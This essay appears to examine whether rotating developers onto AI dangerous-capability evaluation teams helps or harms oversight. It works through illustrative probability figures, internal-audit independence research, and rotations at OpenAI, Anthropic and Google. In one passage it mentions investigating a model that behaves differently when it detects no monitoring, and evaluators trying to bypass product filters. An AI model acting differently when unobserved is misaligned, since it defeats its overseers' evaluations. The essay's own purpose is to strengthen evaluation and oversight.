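Suppose a company has a 0.8 chance of finding a danger, a 0.9 chance of reporting it fully and a 0.9 chance of acting on it. The company then stops 64.8% of dangers. If bringing in developers raises the chance of finding a danger to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the company stops 72.9%.

If the developers also report less frankly, and the chance of a full-strength report, R, falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the benefit disappears, because the company stops the same share of dangers as before (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648). If R falls to 0.75, the company stops about 61% of dangers. Out of 1,000 dangers, its evaluators would find 100 more than before, but the company would stop about 40 fewer.

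If managers listen more to developers than to career evaluators, the chance that they act, A, might rise from 0.9 to 0.95. With R at 0.75, the company would then stop about 64% of dangers, slightly fewer than before it started rotating people.

A scheme like this could easily look successful, because managers would see more findings and like the people who brought them, but could not see how much worse the original results were. Research on company accounts supports considering independence and competence together. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015) argues that the two are jointly important in internal auditors.

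A company can try to get the extra findings without losing candour by dividing the work, as some of the audit departments do. If rotating developers help with the tests and permanent evaluators write the reports, F could be 0.9 while R stays at 0.9. In practice R would probably fall a little, because whoever runs a test influences which odd results colleagues hear about. Permanent evaluators could limit this by reading a random sample of the developers' transcripts.

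### Designing a rotation

The length of the term matters because newcomers take time to become useful. Suppose a developer's chance of finding a danger is 0.7 in her first three months in evaluation and 0.9 afterwards. Suppose too that her chance of reporting it fully is 0.9 at first and 0.75 in the last three months, when she is thinking about her next job. The chance of action stays at 0.9.

| Term | Average chance of stopping a danger |
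|---|---|
| No rotation | 0.65 |
| 6 months | 0.59 |
| 12 months | 0.66 |
| 18 months | 0.68 |
| 24 months | 0.69 |

On these invented figures, a six-month rotation is worse than none and a one-year rotation barely helps. The table leaves out that her inside knowledge will go out of date over much longer terms, because developers change their methods quickly. If her chance of finding a danger drops back to 0.8 after 18 months, a two-year term does slightly worse than an 18-month one. About 18 months therefore seems a sensible place to start. The company could also keep her off final reports for the last three months.

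A developer who rotates onto the evaluation team shouldn't test her own work. Under professional standards for internal auditors, an auditor is presumed biased if she audits an activity she was responsible for within the previous year. A lab could apply the same rule to any model the developer helped train. This would waste some of her knowledge, since she knows those models best, but she could still advise on elicitation as long as a permanent evaluator ran the test and interpreted the result.

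The team a rotating developer will join next needs the same attention as the one she came from. According to FM Magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence*, the Institute of Internal Auditors advises that when a company rotates its head of internal audit, the audit committee should look especially closely at how the audit department treats the area where its head used to work and expects to return. The Institute also advises that the head report to someone outside that area if possible. A lab could likewise check whether a rotating developer's findings become milder when they concern her future colleagues.

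The head of evaluation should appraise an engineer during her term on the evaluation team, and the appraisal should affect her pay and promotion after she returns to her old team. Otherwise, she has little reason in her final months to care what the head of evaluation thinks. The company would also need to check that her old manager had stopped supervising her, which didn't happen for some members of Boeing's unit.

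A permanent core should include the head of evaluation. Hendrix and colleagues cite earlier research that found internal audit quality was lower in departments that rotated their staff, and lower still when the head also rotated. Christ and colleagues' finding about consistent leadership supports the same conclusion. An AI company might also keep at least one permanent evaluator for each area of risk. These evaluators would guide newcomers, as chief petty officers guide young officers, and would remember why the team rejected a particular test two years earlier.

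Before the developer starts in evaluation, the company could guarantee her next post in writing, at the same grade or higher and under a manager whose models she won't have to assess. She would then have less to fear from an unwelcome report. But she might still hope for a better post, and the auditors in the experiments were responding to the hope of promotion rather than the fear of losing their jobs. The company could reduce this temptation by letting her stay in evaluation on equal pay if she wants to.

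A rotation also has to attract good people. Hendrix and colleagues mention research suggesting that high performers would be more interested in internal audit if the work were less tedious, whereas low performers respond to money. A bonus might therefore attract weaker developers. To attract stronger ones, an AI company could instead offer a hard investigation, such as finding out why a model behaves differently when it detects no signs of monitoring.

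Evaluators could rotate in the other direction, spending a year in development before returning to a permanent job in evaluation. This may be safer, because an evaluator who knows her career is in evaluation doesn't need to impress the developers, and she still learns how they work. She might feel loyal to them for a while, and some evaluators would accept offers to stay in development. The experiments on internal auditors didn't test this direction, so the argument depends on the evaluator expecting her next promotion to come from evaluation.

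### What AI companies have done

In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, where their knowledge of a product's weak points may be useful. These jobs involve protecting systems and keeping them running, while evaluators judge whether colleagues' models are dangerous. So the move wasn't a rotation between development and evaluation, even if the engineers later return to their old teams. Some of them could still help evaluators through short assignments, for example by explaining how a product's filters work before the evaluators try to bypass them.

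One move at OpenAI looks more like rotation. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over its Preparedness team in July 2024. According to the newsletter Obsolete, he left the post the following spring and called himself an "intern" on a team working on healthcare applications of AI. He had been a manager since 2009 and hadn't contributed code for 11 years.

Candela described this as a return to hands-on work, and it seems to have been a personal career change. OpenAI said he would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity", which is vaguer than a fixed term with a planned return. His predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had also left the post for development work when OpenAI reassigned him to AI reasoning. After two such moves in under a year, staff could reasonably see the job as a stage in a development career. The audit research suggests this expectation can affect people's judgement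 even if no one has promised them anything.

OpenAI rotates the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group. The company told Obsolete that one-year terms would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives. The rotation changes who leads the committee but doesn't move staff between development and evaluation. A year may also be too short, since a new chair might spend several months learning how earlier decisions were made.

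A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. A temporary assignment of a few weeks with the evaluators could have given the employee those answers without a change of manager.

The software industry has had a scheme closer to true rotation. Under Google's Mission Control programme, developers spend about six months in site reliability engineering, the group that keeps the company's services running, and can then return to development. The comparison with AI evaluation is imperfect, because a dangerous ability in a model is easier to miss than a service outage. A developer therefore probably takes longer to become useful in evaluation than in reliability work.

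An AI company could fairly easily test whether rotation worked for its own evaluators by planting 100 known problems in test models and giving the same models to a group of permanent evaluators and a group of rotating developers, each writing its own reports. Suppose the permanent evaluators found 80 problems and reported 72 of them without understating their severity, while the developers found 90 but reported only 68 that way. The company would know that the developers were better at finding problems and that someone else should write up the results. Participants might guess that some problems were planted and report more frankly than usual, so the company would have to mix the exercise into ordinary work without announcing it.
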